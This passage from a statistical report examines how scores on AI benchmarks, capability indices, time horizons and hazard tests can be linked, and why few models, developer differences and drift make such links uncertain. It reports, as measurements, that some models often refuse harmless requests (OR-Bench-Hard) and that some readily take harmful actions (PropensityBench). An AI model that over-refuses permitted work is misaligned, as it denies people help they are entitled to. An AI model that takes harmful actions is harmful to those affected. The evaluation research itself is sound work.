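A small set of models also limits how many separate abilities an analyst can find. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) compares ten models on 23 cybersecurity tasks and concludes that adding tasks may not add much variety to what the tests measure. That may be true, but the small number of models partly explains the finding. Once the analyst subtracts each task's average, scores from ten models can vary in at most nine independent ways, however different the 23 tasks are. A specialised skill that none of the ten models has would not show up in the scores.

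### From a capability index to a time horizon

The best-known projection between AI measures runs from a general capability score to METR's time horizon. To make the numbers on their capability scale easier to interpret, Ho and colleagues took the models that also had a METR horizon, chose about 60 percent of them at random, and fitted a straight line from capability to the logarithm of the horizon. They used the other 40 percent to check the line, which is

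time horizon = e^(3.69 × C − 4.58)

where C is the capability score and the horizon is in minutes. An increase of 0.1 in capability multiplies the predicted horizon by 1.45. For GPT-5, with a capability of 2.65, the formula gives 181 minutes, and METR measured 138 on the version of its test in use at the time.

The line had an R² of 0.85. R² is the share of the variation in a quantity that a prediction accounts for, so 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. On its own, FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics problems, had an R² of 0.97, and the science test GPQA Diamond had 0.75. Based on these figures, an analyst might choose to predict horizons from FrontierMath and ignore the index.

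Ho and colleagues warn against reading it that way, because only about ten models had both a FrontierMath score and a horizon. If all ten were independent and counted towards the R², its 95 percent interval would run from 0.87 to 0.99, which is still high. But if the 60–40 split applied here, the fit was tested on only about four models, and the interval would run from 0.2 to almost 1. The FrontierMath result is also one of the best from many attempts. Of the 38 benchmarks, 20 shared fewer than five models with METR's data, too few for a fit. The other 18 had a median R² of 0.62. Six of them had a higher R² than the index, but none of the six shared more than 13 models with METR, while the index shared about twice as many. When an analyst fits 18 small samples, some will look excellent by luck and others will look terrible. The programming test SWE-bench Verified had a negative R², which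 means that its predictions were worse than guessing the average.

A formula with an R² of 0.85 can still be far off for individual models. Ten of the models in Ho and colleagues' published list also have horizons on METR's version 1.0. The formula is typically off by a factor of 1.6 for these ten, and its predictions are too low for all five Claude models among them. For the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it predicts 8 minutes, while METR measured 19. The R² is high mainly because the ten horizons range from about 5 minutes to 138, a factor of more than 25.

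A prediction for a new model therefore needs a wide interval. Suppose the model has a capability of 3.0, for which the formula gives 11 hours. Individual models scatter around the line by about 0.7 of a doubling. The line was fitted to about 16 models, nearly all weaker than the new one, which adds an error of roughly 0.5 of a doubling at a capability of 3.0. The capability score is also uncertain. On its current index, which uses different units, Epoch AI gives o3 a score of 147.1, with a 90 percent interval from 145.3 to 148.5. In the formula's units, that is a standard error of about 0.05, which adds another 0.3 of a doubling. The square root of the sum of the three squared errors is about 0.9 of a doubling, so the 95 percent interval runs from about 3 to 40 hours.

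The interval would be wider still if the 16 models are related, and it assumes that the straight line continues beyond the data. Ho and colleagues extend the line much further than this example does, to a capability of about 4.4 in October 2028, and obtain a horizon of 17 weeks, with an interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks. On the rough figures above, the error in the line alone would be a factor of five in either direction at that capability, so the upper end of their interval is probably too low.

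Analysts should not invert the formula to estimate capability from a horizon. A regression in that direction, on the same models, would have a slope 15 percent lower than that of the inverted formula. Similarly, a chart from Epoch AI converts an index score into an expected score on each benchmark, but using it to convert a single benchmark score into an index score would exaggerate how far the model is from the average.

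A later attempt predicted time horizons for a new model, Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic publishes its own version of Epoch's index, with internal benchmarks added, but only as a chart. For *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, a statistical consultant who has worked with both METR and Epoch read the values off the chart and fitted a line to the logarithm of the horizons. The R² for the 50 percent horizon was above 0.99. The predicted 50 percent horizon for Mythos Preview was 40.3 hours. The predicted 80 percent horizon, the length of task that a model completes four times out of five, was 5.5 hours. The post gave no uncertainty intervals.

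METR then measured an 80 percent horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes, so the prediction was too high by a factor of 1.8. *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI* explains that METR had tested an early version of the model, while Anthropic's index described the version it launched in April 2026. The error may therefore reflect a difference between the two versions rather than a fault in the line. An error of this size would also be unsurprising with an interval like the one above. The prediction of 40.3 hours is even harder to check, because METR regards measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks.

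The prediction also changed without any new information about Mythos Preview's horizon. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8, it calculated that model's score from 11 evaluations instead of the 25 used before, and the values for earlier models on its chart shifted slightly. Refitting the line lowered the predicted 80 percent horizon for Mythos Preview from 5.5 hours to 4.6 and the 50 percent horizon from 40.3 hours to 33.8. An interval based on the scatter around one version of the line does not include this source of error.

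The horizons also have errors. In a METR (2026) note on their limitations, a main contributor to the original time-horizon paper says that many people overstate how precise the horizons are.

### Six models and four curves

A projection also requires a choice of curve, and several curves may fit a handful of models equally well. For example, Costa compared MMLU with MMLU-Pro, which has harder questions and more answer options and so is not simply a new version of the same test. Costa had scores on both tests for six systems and fitted a straight line after expressing the scores in each of four forms. These were raw percentages (linear), their logarithms (logarithmic), log-odds (logit), and the point on a bell curve below which that percentage of cases would fall (probit).

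The slopes were 0.976 for logit, 1.043 for probit, 1.312 for linear and 1.984 for logarithmic. They differ because each form expresses the same six points in different units, so whether the link looks like a simple shift in difficulty depends on the units. A slope near 1 in the logit form means that moving from MMLU to MMLU-Pro cuts every system's odds of a right answer by about the same factor. A slope near 2 in the logarithmic form means that a system with a 1 percent higher MMLU score, in relative terms, tends to have a 2 percent higher MMLU-Pro score.

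All four slopes are consistent with one another if the six systems average about 75 percent on MMLU and 50 percent on MMLU-Pro. The table is centred on that point and shows the MMLU-Pro score each form would predict.

| Form | 65 on MMLU | 80 on MMLU | 90 on MMLU | 98 on MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 39 | 57 | 75 | 94 |
| Probit | 38 | 57 | 74 | 92 |
| Linear | 37 | 57 | 70 | 80 |
| Logarithmic | 38 | 57 | 72 | 85 |

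Between 65 and 80 on MMLU, the four predictions differ by at most 2 points. A single model's particular strengths could easily move its score by more than that, so scores from six models in this range are not enough to tell which curve is right. At 98, where a much stronger model might score, the predictions differ by 14 points.

A confidence interval for the slope assumes that the chosen form is correct, so it leaves out the error from choosing the wrong form. Costa's 95 percent interval for the logit slope, 0.793 to 1.159, gives predictions of 90 to 96 for a model that scores 98 on MMLU. The linear and logarithmic predictions, 80 and 85, are well outside that range. Six models give little reason to believe that the logit form is correct, and they don't show that its slope is 1 either. Costa calculates that the data had a 6 percent chance of detecting a departure from 1 as large as the observed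 one, barely more than the test's 5 percent false-positive rate.

An analyst can prefer a curve for reasons other than fit, such as keeping scores between 0 and 100 percent. The logit and probit forms do this, while the linear form would give a negative MMLU-Pro score to a system with 30 percent on MMLU. But Costa points out that staying within the limits does not make either form correct. Like the circle arc, both assume that perfect scores on the two tests correspond. For a hazard test, the safest course is to calculate the linked score under several forms. If the scores fall on both sides of the threshold, the developer should run the second test instead of relying on the link.

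### Predicting hazard results from general benchmarks

Developers run general benchmarks on nearly every model, so a reliable way to project hazard test results from them would be valuable. Analysts should check a projection by its held-out error, which they measure by fitting the link on some models and comparing its predictions for other models with their actual scores. Much of the evidence from such checks concerns general tasks.

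Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, ran 65 models from 26 organisations on 163 tasks. They repeatedly fitted an item response model with several abilities to the results of 55 models and predicted those of the other ten. From a new model's answers to 16 well-chosen questions, the method predicted its scores on 112 tasks it had not taken, with an average error below 7 percentage points. With 128 questions, the error was below 6 points. Fitting several abilities gave better predictions than fitting one, as one would expect if the tasks measure different things.

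If the errors follow a bell curve, an average error of 7 points means a standard deviation of about 9, compared with 6.5 around the projection in the running example. That is accurate enough to identify a weak model, but not to tell whether a strong one is above or below a nearby threshold. The method still needs common models, because it uses the 55 models' results on the tasks it predicts. Krumdick and colleagues chose the ten held-out models at random, so the fitting data could include newer models and close relatives of the held-out ones. They also left reasoning models out of the main analysis.

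*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tests a harder case that is closer to what a developer needs. It fits each prediction method to earlier models and applies it to eight models from the next period. The errors varied widely between periods. For every method except one, they grew as the new models moved beyond the strongest model in the earlier data. The exception uses an AI judge to compare two models' written work on tests that have become too easy. However, judges that predated reasoning models underestimated the capability of those models in early 2025.

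Some safety results hardly depend on general capability. *PropensityBench* (2025) measures how readily models take harmful actions, and finds a correlation of only about 0.10 between a model's general quality and its safety. A projection would put a model two standard deviations above the average in quality only 0.2 standard deviations above the average in safety. A concordance would give the model with the highest quality score the highest safety score, even though Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the highest-rated models in the study, was also among the most prone to harmful actions.

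*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes a projection from benchmark scores to the outcome that matters most, how much a model helps a person do harm. Researchers would use past trials with human participants to learn how the two are related, then predict the outcome for each new model. They would run another trial only as a spot check or when the prediction crosses a threshold. The predictors could differ by field, such as biology exams for biological risk and coding tests for cyberattacks. But trials with human participants can take months, so few models will have been through one. With seven models and a correlation as high as 0.9, the 95 percent interval for a new model two standard deviations above the average would extend 22 points either way on a scale like Y's. With thirty models, it would extend 14 points.

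## Whether a link holds for other developers' models and for newer ones

The standard errors so far assume that the next model comes from the same process as the thirty models used to estimate the link. This is often false, because the next model may come from a developer with no models among the thirty and will usually be newer than all of them.

### Measuring population invariance

Dorans and Holland (2000), in *Population Invariance and the Equatability of Tests*, note that equating functions should be population invariant by definition, while links between tests that can't be equated may come out differently for different groups of examinees. They introduced a measure of how much such a link varies. The analyst estimates the link once from all the examinees and once from each subgroup, and then calculates, for a given score on X,

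RMSD = √(Σ w_j (L_j − L)²) ÷ σ_Y

Here L is the linked score from the pooled data, L_j is the linked score from subgroup j alone, w_j is the subgroup's share of the examinees, and σ_Y is the standard deviation of scores on Y. RMSD is the root mean square difference. A second version averages the squared differences over all scores on X to give one figure for the whole link.

For example, two developers might each have eight models with both scores. If a score of 70 on X links to 64 for the first developer's models, 56 for the second's and 60 for all sixteen, each developer's link is 4 points from the pooled link. The RMSD is 4 ÷ 15, or 0.27.

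To judge whether such a value is large, psychometricians compare it with a "difference that matters", usually half of one step on the reporting scale, because rounding would often hide anything smaller. In *Theoretical and Empirical Standard Errors for Two Population Invariance Measures*, von Davier, Manalo and Rijmen (2008) divide this difference by the standard deviation too, so that both figures are in the same units. If developers report Y in whole percentages, the difference that matters is half a point, or 0.033 standard deviations, which is a strict limit for a hazard test. A developer that can tolerate an error of 3 points near its threshold could use 0.2 instead, provided it chooses that limit before seeing the data.

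### How much variation chance produces

Two subgroups with the same true link will still give different estimates. In the running example, models deviate from the link by 6.7 points, so a mean link estimated from eight of them has a standard error of 6.7 ÷ √8, or 2.4 points. With two groups of this size, the pooled link lies halfway between the two estimates, and each group typically differs from it by 1.7 points (0.11 standard deviations), more than three times the half-point difference that matters. In about three out of four such comparisons, an analyst who used half a point as the limit would wrongly conclude that the link varies.

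For N models split into J groups of equal size, chance alone typically produces an RMSD of 6.7 × √((J − 1) ÷ N) points, before dividing by the standard deviation. Splitting the same models into more groups therefore increases the RMSD produced by chance. Thirty models from five developers would give 2.4 points. With two groups, each would need 90 models to reduce this to half a point. Two groups of 3,000 students each would give less than 0.1 points.

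These figures are for the mean link. Linear links also have errors in their slopes. For a model that scores 80 on X, the linear links for two groups of eight would typically differ from the pooled link by 3.7 points, so the measure is noisiest for frontier models.

The same noise makes real differences hard to detect. With eight models in each group, the difference between the two mean links has a standard error of 3.4 points. If the true links were 5 points apart, a significance test would detect the difference only about a third of the time. The true difference would have to be 9.4 points for the test to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it.

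Failing to find a difference is also weak evidence that there is none. *Measuring Subpopulation Invariance in Test Equating with Equivalence Testing* notes that perfect invariance is unlikely, so the useful question is whether the departure is large enough to matter. An equivalence test assumes that the links differ by more than a tolerable amount and rejects that assumption only if the data contradict it. With two groups of eight models, the interval normally used for this test extends 5.5 points either way. Even if the two estimated links were identical, the analyst could not conclude that the true links agree to within 5 points. A real difference would also be hard to detect with so few models.

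Analysts can divide the same models by developer, by release date, by whether the weights are public, or by whether the model reasons before it answers. A link that holds across developers may still differ between open and closed models. But if analysts make four independent comparisons, each with a 5 percent false-positive rate, they have a 19 percent chance of at least one false alarm.

Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, show how much item estimates can vary between groups of models that differ only by chance. They collected answers from up to 192 models on eight safety benchmarks and estimated a difficulty and a slope for each item. They then split the models at random into two halves, picked the 25 items with the steepest slopes in one half, and compared the slopes of the same items in the other. The slopes in the second half averaged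 only 28 percent of those in the first on AdvBench, which tests whether models refuse harmful requests, and 38 percent on HarmBench, a similar test. Some of the drop is inevitable, because the steepest 25 items will include many that were steep by luck. When the fit included assumptions that pull extreme values towards typical ones, the figures rose to 68 and 76 percent. Estimates from a comparison of two developers with a tenth as many models would be even noisier.

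### Differences between developers

Larger collections of results give better evidence on whether developers differ. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* uses principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sums of benchmark scores that account for the most variation between models. The first component accounts for about half of that variation. Its largest weights are all positive and similar in size, so it represents general capability.

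The second component has positive weights on tests where an agent operates software or plays a game, and negative weights on two tests of visual understanding and on the hardest tier of FrontierMath. It is called "Claudiness" because its five highest-scoring models are all Claude models from Anthropic, while the five lowest-scoring are all from OpenAI.

How much this affects a link depends on which tests it joins. OSWorld, a test of using a computer's desktop, has a weight of 0.35 on the second component, and the hardest tier of FrontierMath has a weight of −0.26. A link between them based on OpenAI's models would tend to underestimate a Claude model's OSWorld score. The Agent Company, a test of office work, has a weight of 0.42, so Claudiness raises scores on both it and OSWorld, and a link between those two would have much less of this error. By the same reasoning, a link from a written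 cybersecurity exam to a hacking test for agents is more likely to differ by developer than a link between two hacking tests for agents.

The evidence for this component is not strong. Epoch AI describes it as borderline significant compared with components from random data of the same shape. Many scores were missing, and Epoch filled each gap using the five most similar models. The models most similar to a Claude model are probably often other Claude models, so this step may have made each developer's models look more distinctive than they are.

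The Rosetta Stone fit shows a similar pattern. Claude models score higher than it predicts on SWE-bench Verified, and Gemini models do so on GeoBench. Ho and colleagues call this weak evidence that Anthropic concentrates more on code and less on tasks with images, and that Google DeepMind does the reverse. The two analyses agree, but this adds little evidence because they use essentially the same data.

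The correlation r between related models' deviations, which determines the effective sample size, also roughly indicates how large developer differences could be. If r is 0.5, a developer's models share half the variance of their deviations, and the developers' own links would scatter around the general one with a standard deviation of 4.7 points, or 0.32 on the RMSD scale. If r is 0.1, the standard deviation would be 2.1 points, or 0.14. Both are far above the half-point difference that matters, but a comparison of two groups of eight could easily miss either.

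Differences between developers harm a link only when they make a group of models gain on one test relative to the other. If the group is better on every benchmark, the link can still hold. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, analysed more than 4,000 models on a public leaderboard and found that who contributed a model explained about 9 percent of the variance relevant to rankings, more than its architecture did. "Contributor" is a loose category that also picks up differences in documentation and in where a model came from. They also report that post-training, the later stages that shape a model's behaviour, can affect some benchmarks in opposite directions, so such relative gains can occur.

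Whether such differences will remain small depends on why AI benchmark scores correlate. Epoch AI distinguishes two explanations. On the "deep" explanation, a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer that improves it improves performance on all of them. On the "contingent" explanation, the abilities are separate, and scores rise together because customers want all of the abilities and developers work on them all. The two explanations look nearly the same in benchmark data, but if the contingent one is right, a link depends on what developers have chosen to work on and could fail when a developer changes its priorities. Epoch treats Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent explanation. The heavy spending on specialized training data may be stronger evidence, though developers might buy such data even if its benefits spread widely.

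### Why an old link may fail for newer models

Population drift, the change over time in the kind of models that take the tests, can make a link inaccurate even if every developer's models follow it today. The simplest reason is that new models score outside the range of the old ones. In the running example, the best of the thirty models scores about 80 on X. At an X score of 65, the linear link, the circle arc and the logistic curve all give between 55 and 56 on Y. At 95, the linear link gives 85 and the other two give 93. The thirty models provide no direct evidence about which is right, and the linear link's standard error of 3.8 points at that score does not account for this disagreement.

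New AI models quickly score above the range used to fit a link. The Epoch Capabilities Index applies the Rosetta Stone method to a growing collection of results. In August 2025, the highest model on the index available for fitting a link was GPT-5, at 150. Within a year, developers had released more than thirty models that Epoch AI places above it. According to The Decoder, the index's leader changed 17 times after February 2024, and the median stay at the top was about seven weeks.

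A new training method can also change the relation between two tests even if models stay within the old range, and reasoning models are the clearest candidate for such a change. In a study of four measures of capability, Epoch AI found strong evidence that progress had sped up on three, seemingly because of reasoning models. If progress on the fourth kept its old pace, its relation to the other three has changed, and a link fitted to earlier models would now predict values on the fourth that are too high. But the lack of strong evidence for a speed-up on the fourth could also mean that its data were too noisy.

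Links between safety tests may be even less likely to hold, because safety scores can depend heavily on what developers decide a model should do. OR-Bench-Hard tests whether models answer harmless requests that look harmful. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that ability on it had correlations of between −0.67 and −0.77 with ability on two tests of refusing harmful requests. So current models that refuse more of the harmful requests also tend to refuse more of the harmless ones. But a model could refuse all the harmful requests and still answer all the harmless ones. If developers trained models to tell the two apart more reliably, a link based on current models would predict the wrong scores for the new ones.

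Developers can also train a model for the kind of task in a test without using the test's own questions. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (2025), Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt argue that this distorts comparisons between models. It also distorts links if developers prepare more for one test than the other. Suppose X is public and Y is private, and practice on tasks like those in X adds 8 points to a new model's score on X and nothing on Y. A model that would have scored 70 on X then scores 78, and the link predicts 68 on Y instead of the correct 60. Practice on tasks like those in Y has the opposite effect. The link then predicts too low a score on Y, which makes a model look less dangerous than it is if Y tests for hazards. Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models optimize more aggressively for benchmarks than developers of closed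 ones. If so, a link from a public benchmark to a private hazard test would tend to overestimate open-weight models' hazard scores when it was fitted to closed models.

A forecast by Ho and colleagues shows how a change in training can disrupt a trend. They extrapolated frontier capability from the data available at the start of September 2024 and slightly underestimated what developers achieved over the following year. Every model that advanced the frontier after October 2024 was a reasoning model. Ho and colleagues deliberately chose the least favourable starting date, just as reasoning models appeared, so an average forecast should be more accurate. The forecast shows that the process behind the models changed, but it relates capability to time rather than one test to another, so links between tests could still have held. Reasoning models may not be the whole explanation either, because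 Ho and colleagues estimate that progress sped up around April 2024, several months before the first of them appeared.

### Withdrawn models and chains of links

If the link between X and Y drifts, analysts can re-estimate it with current models as long as testers keep running both tests. But when a developer replaces a test, many of the old common models are no longer available to take the new version. This is partly why METR could re-estimate only 14 of its 33 models.

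The models that remain tend to be the newer and stronger ones. If only the ten strongest of the thirty were left to take a new version of Y, the link would rest on a third as many models, with about half the spread in ability. The standard error of the slope would be roughly three times as large. The link might still work for models close to those ten in ability, but it would provide little information about how scores on the old and new versions compare for weaker models, which analysts need to know to measure progress.

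After a test has been replaced several times, the only way to link the first version to the latest may be through every version in between. Suppose a developer has replaced its test four times, and each link uses a different set of thirty models that took both versions and has a standard error of 2.7 points. If the errors are independent and the slopes are close to 1, the variances add, so the standard error over the whole chain is √4 × 2.7, or 5.4 points. A linked score of 70 then has a 95 percent interval from 59 to 81, which is at least as wide as the interval from a single link through seven models.

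Random errors build up in this way only because the common models change. If the same thirty models took all five versions, any good luck they had on the third would raise linked scores in the step to that version and lower them by the same amount in the next step. The chain of linear links would therefore give exactly the same result as a direct link from the first version to the fifth. If those two versions still correlated at 0.9, the error would be 2.7 points.

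Systematic errors add up faster than random ones. If every link understates new models' scores by 1 point, perhaps because each developer trains a little more for the older version of the test, then after four links the scores are 4 points too low, while the random error has only doubled. The standard error would not include this systematic error.

### Changes in the models and changes in the test

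When new models don't fit an old link, either the test or the models may have changed. If the test has become harder, one adjustment corrects every model's scores. If the new models differ in kind from the old ones, they need their own link, and the old link still works for the old models.

Retesting old models can show whether the test has changed or the new models are different, because a model with fixed weights should repeat its old score apart from luck. Suppose new models score 6 points lower on Y than the link predicts. If old models also score 6 points lower when they retake Y, the test has changed. If they repeat their earlier scores, the new models are different. If they drop by 2 points, the test accounts for 2 of the 6 points and the new models for the other 4. A test can change even when its tasks stay the same, because of changes to the scaffold, the AI judge that marks the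 answers, or a website that the tasks rely on. For example, o3's time horizon dropped when METR switched its software.

Leaked questions are harder to classify because the text of the test stays the same and models trained before the leak repeat their old scores. Later models may score higher because they were trained on the answers. Retesting the older models would therefore point to a change in the newer ones, although the remedy is to replace the questions. A tester who suspects a leak can give the newer models fresh questions that are equally hard for the older models. If the newer models do clearly better on the old questions than on the fresh ones, they were probably trained on the old ones.

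Retesting also assumes that the model is still the same, which outsiders can't be sure of when they reach it through a developer's or reseller's interface. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues propose two checks. The first estimates the model's ability from 40 items and compares the result with an earlier estimate. This would miss a replacement of equal ability, so the second compares the model's answers to selected questions with answers recorded earlier. They tried the second check on 16 models with 500 questions each. Because even an unchanged model doesn't repeat all its answers, they first measured how often models gave different answers to the same question.

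### Scores that move when the model has not

A model's published score on a common scale can change even when the model and the tests stay the same. Epoch AI fits its index jointly to all the data, so each new model or result can shift a benchmark's estimated difficulty and therefore the scores of every model that took it. Epoch warns that values may move slightly even for models with no new data.

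Two editions of the index show how large the changes can be. The first column of figures comes from an Epoch AI table of models released up to December 2025, and the second comes from a later one with releases into August 2026.

| Model | Earlier edition | Later edition | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 153.99 | 153.06 | −0.93 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 152.88 | 151.73 | −1.15 |
| GPT-5.2 | 152.03 | 153.31 | +1.28 |
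| GPT-5 Pro | 150.33 | 150.29 | −0.04 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 149.93 | 149.97 | +0.04 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 140.45 | 142.99 | +2.54 |
| Llama 3-70B | 119.12 | 122.56 | +3.44 |
| LLaMA-7B | 91.44 | 95.96 | +4.52 |
| Dolly 2.0-12b | 81.86 | 88.80 | +6.94 |

Gemini 3 Pro led GPT-5.2 by about 2 points in the earlier edition and trails it by 0.25 in the later one. The frontier has advanced by 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared, so this shift equals about two months of progress. This shift is an extreme case among the leading models. The ten highest models in the earlier edition, excluding GPT-5, moved by 0.7 points on average, or two to three weeks of progress.

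These moves are small compared with the gaps between generations of models, but not compared with the gaps between competing models. Among the models released by the start of August 2026, the top four (Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol) are within 1.4 points of one another, with at most 0.8 points between one and the next. A refit could easily reorder them. Epoch's 90 percent intervals are already a reason for caution, since the one for Claude Fable 5 is more than 6 points wide. In the earlier edition, the intervals for Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 overlapped for most of their length, so a reader who considered them would not have been surprised when the order changed.

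The scores that changed most between the two editions belong to old, weak models. Epoch fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150, so those two scores can't change and have no published intervals. Errors in their estimated capability affect the scores of all the other models, and the effect grows with distance from the two fixed points. Dolly 2.0-12b was 48 points below Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the earlier edition and 41 below in the later one. A trend line that starts from such models would be noticeably flatter in the later edition.

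Refitting is unlikely to be the only cause. Some models have new benchmark results, and Epoch has changed its procedure. The earlier edition lists many models at a particular setting, such as GPT-5.2 at its highest level of reasoning, while the later one lists only the model. AIgazine, a news site, reports that Epoch began to use each model's best result across all settings. The fixed points have also changed. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* fixed GPT-5 at its medium setting at 150, but the edition with models up to December 2025 used GPT-5 at its high setting instead. If the medium setting is 1 point weaker on the present scale, the switch shrank every distance on the index by about 5 percent.

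This matters if anyone writes index scores into rules. Tech Jacks Solutions (2026), a secondary source, put GPT-5.5 Pro at 159 in the spring, with a 90 percent interval of about 155 to 161. Epoch's later table lists it at 161.7. If a regulator had imposed extra duties on models scoring 160 or more, GPT-5.5 Pro would have been exempt in the spring and covered by August, without any change to the model. To prevent this, the rule would have to name an edition of the index as well as a score, but a fixed edition has no estimates for later benchmarks or models.

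## Moderation: whether expert judgement avoids the problem of few models

Equating, concordance and projection normally rely on models that took both tests. Moderation relies instead on a shared external test (statistical moderation) or on judges who apply a written standard (social moderation). A shortage of models is a bigger problem for statistical moderation than for the other methods, even though moderation is the loosest form of linking.

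### Adjusting marks to a common exam

In New South Wales, a student's final result in most Higher School Certificate courses combines a state exam mark with a mark from the school. Schools set and mark their own tasks, so the state's education authority, NESA, adjusts their marks to make them comparable. According to NESA's *Assessment moderation*, it converts each school's marks in a course using a curve that gives them the same mean, highest and lowest values as those students' exam marks. The students stay in the order the school ranked them, but the exam determines the level and spread of their marks.

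NESA illustrates this with a group of six students. The last column of the table repeats the calculation as if student A had a bad day and scored 72 in the exam instead of 92.

| Student | School mark | Exam mark | Adjusted school mark | Adjusted school mark if A scores 72 in the exam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 92 | 92 | 80 |
| B | 78 | 72 | 77 | 72 |
| C | 75 | 80 | 74 | 70 |
| D | 58 | 60 | 59 | 60 |
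| E | 55 | 50 | 57 | 58 |
| F | 40 | 55 | 50 | 50 |

Because A had a bad day, B loses five marks and C loses four, although neither did anything differently. To guard against this, NESA leaves out students whose exam marks are much lower than their school marks suggest, fits the curve to the others, and then applies that curve to everyone. But in such a small group, a curve fitted to the other five students would convert A's school mark of 90 to 102 out of 100.

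If developers used a public benchmark as the exam, student A would be a developer's strongest model, which has a large influence on the curve and matters most for safety. If a faulty scaffold spoiled that model's benchmark run, the developer's next-best models would look weaker too. VCAA's *Statistical moderation*, which describes a similar system in Victoria, points out that unexpectedly good and bad exam results tend to cancel out in a class of typical size, but a developer with only four models can't rely on this.

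A standard deviation estimated from four scores has a relative standard error of 1 ÷ √(2 × 3), or about 40 percent. If the true value is 15 points, the estimate could easily be 9 or 21. Part of this error cancels because the same four models take both tests. The ratio of the two standard deviations sets the slope of the adjustment, and with a correlation of 0.9 between the tests, that ratio is still typically off by more than 20 percent.

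With few models, statistical moderation fails first because it adjusts each developer's models separately instead of pooling them. Thirty models from seven developers would form groups of about four. The best of four models would on average score about one standard deviation above the group's mean. With the running example's spread and correlation, the formula for a linear link gives an adjusted score at that level a standard error of 4.7 points, though the formula is only a rough guide with so few models. Comparing the best models of two developers takes two such adjustments, so the difference has a standard error of 6.6 points. A single link through thirty common models would have a standard error of 1.7 points at the same level.

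Schools with few students have the same problem. VCAA's *Small group partnerships for school-based assessment* recommends that schools with fewer than five students in a subject join with another school, and SCSA's *Small group moderation* shows that Western Australia requires this for fewer than six. Partner schools in Western Australia must set identical tasks, use the same marking keys and test under the same conditions. AI developers could hardly use this arrangement to link different hazard tests, because two developers that followed it would be using the same test.

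### Judging against a written standard

Western Australia's partner schools also use a form of social moderation to turn marks into grades. They rank all their students in one list and look for points where the standard of work seems to change. Teachers then read the work of students on either side of each point, compare it with written descriptions of the grades, and agree on the cut-offs with the other schools. SCSA forbids cut-offs fixed in advance or generated by a computer. In *Comparability Across Assessments*, Burton and Linn (1994) looked to England's "moderation by inspection" and statistical moderation for ways to compare American performance tests with national standards.

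One argument for social moderation is that it avoids the problem of few models. A mean and a standard deviation describe a group, but a judge can compare one model's work with a written standard even if no other model exists. Suppose one panel finds from test X that a model could give real help to a novice, and another panel finds the same about a different model from test Y. Both models then meet the same standard, even if no model took both tests.

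The argument holds if both panels understand "real help" in the same way. Judges learn what the phrase covers from examples, and they have few examples when there are few models. Suppose the cut-off is likely to fall about one standard deviation above the average. Among 3,000 students with the running example's spread of scores, nearly 50 would score within half a point of it, so teachers could compare work that differed only slightly. With twelve models, neighbours on the ranked list would be about 5 points apart there. The judges could put the cut-off anywhere in that gap without changing any model's level, and would discover that they disagreed only when a new model scored within it.

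### What experts infer from a benchmark result

Experts can draw different conclusions from the same evidence. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) asked cybersecurity experts how likely a criminal group would be to create and deploy malware successfully with an AI model's help. The experts started from a 25 percent chance of success without a model. They then saw five hacking challenges from CyBench, which had taken the fastest human teams between 7 minutes and five and a half hours to solve. For each challenge, they had to assume that it was the hardest one the model could solve. They made a first estimate alone, discussed it in one of two groups, and revised it.

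Eleven of the twenty invited experts accepted, and seven answered all the questions. Murray and colleagues excluded the answers of two experts who had misread the question. The published table has five estimates for the fourth challenge, which took the fastest team 244 minutes.

| Expert | Group | Estimate before discussion | Estimate after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 55% | 60% |
| 3 | A | 40% | 55% |
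| 4 | A | 60% | 60% |
| 5 | B | 35% | 33% |
| 7 | B | 32% | 33% |

Discussion brought the members of each group closer to agreement but widened the gap between the groups' averages from 18 points to 25. Group A reasoned that many criminal groups lack technical skill, so a model that can solve hard challenges would help them a lot. Group B thought the challenges were isolated puzzles and that real malware development is messier. The organisers had put colleagues in different groups, so differences between employers probably don't explain the split.

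If the five estimates were independent, their average of 48 percent would have a 95 percent interval from 31 to 66. But the experts had discussed their answers, so their estimates count as closer to two independent ones than five, and the interval should be wider. A panel that agrees after discussion may have settled on one of several reasonable views. Discussion can also correct mistakes, as it may have on the first challenge, where one expert's estimate fell from 75 percent to 30.

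This method avoids the shortage of models because the question was about an imaginary model. A moderation exercise could also use imaginary models to fill the gaps between real ones. But the experts asked whether the model could solve the challenge every time or only once, and whether one challenge could represent all others that take people the same amount of time. Judges would find the answers in a real model's record, whereas they may each assume something different about an imaginary one.

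Later panels have been similar in size. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) used nine experts, chosen for convenience. Each expert had to make 50 estimates for one ransomware scenario with ten risk factors and five levels of AI capability. Larger panels are possible. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) had 272 experts, though they ranked risks in general and did not interpret test results.

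Researchers have also tried using AI models as experts. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes a simulated panel alongside a human one, and *Scalable Delphi* (2026) proposes a way to evaluate such panels. *Scalable Delphi* cites an earlier study in which AI ratings of scenarios correlated only moderately with human ratings and had a positive bias. Simulated experts are cheap, but they may share errors. If their errors were as strongly correlated as those of the three forecasting models in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, a hundred of them would be equivalent to only 1.3 independent experts.

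### Developers' hazard levels

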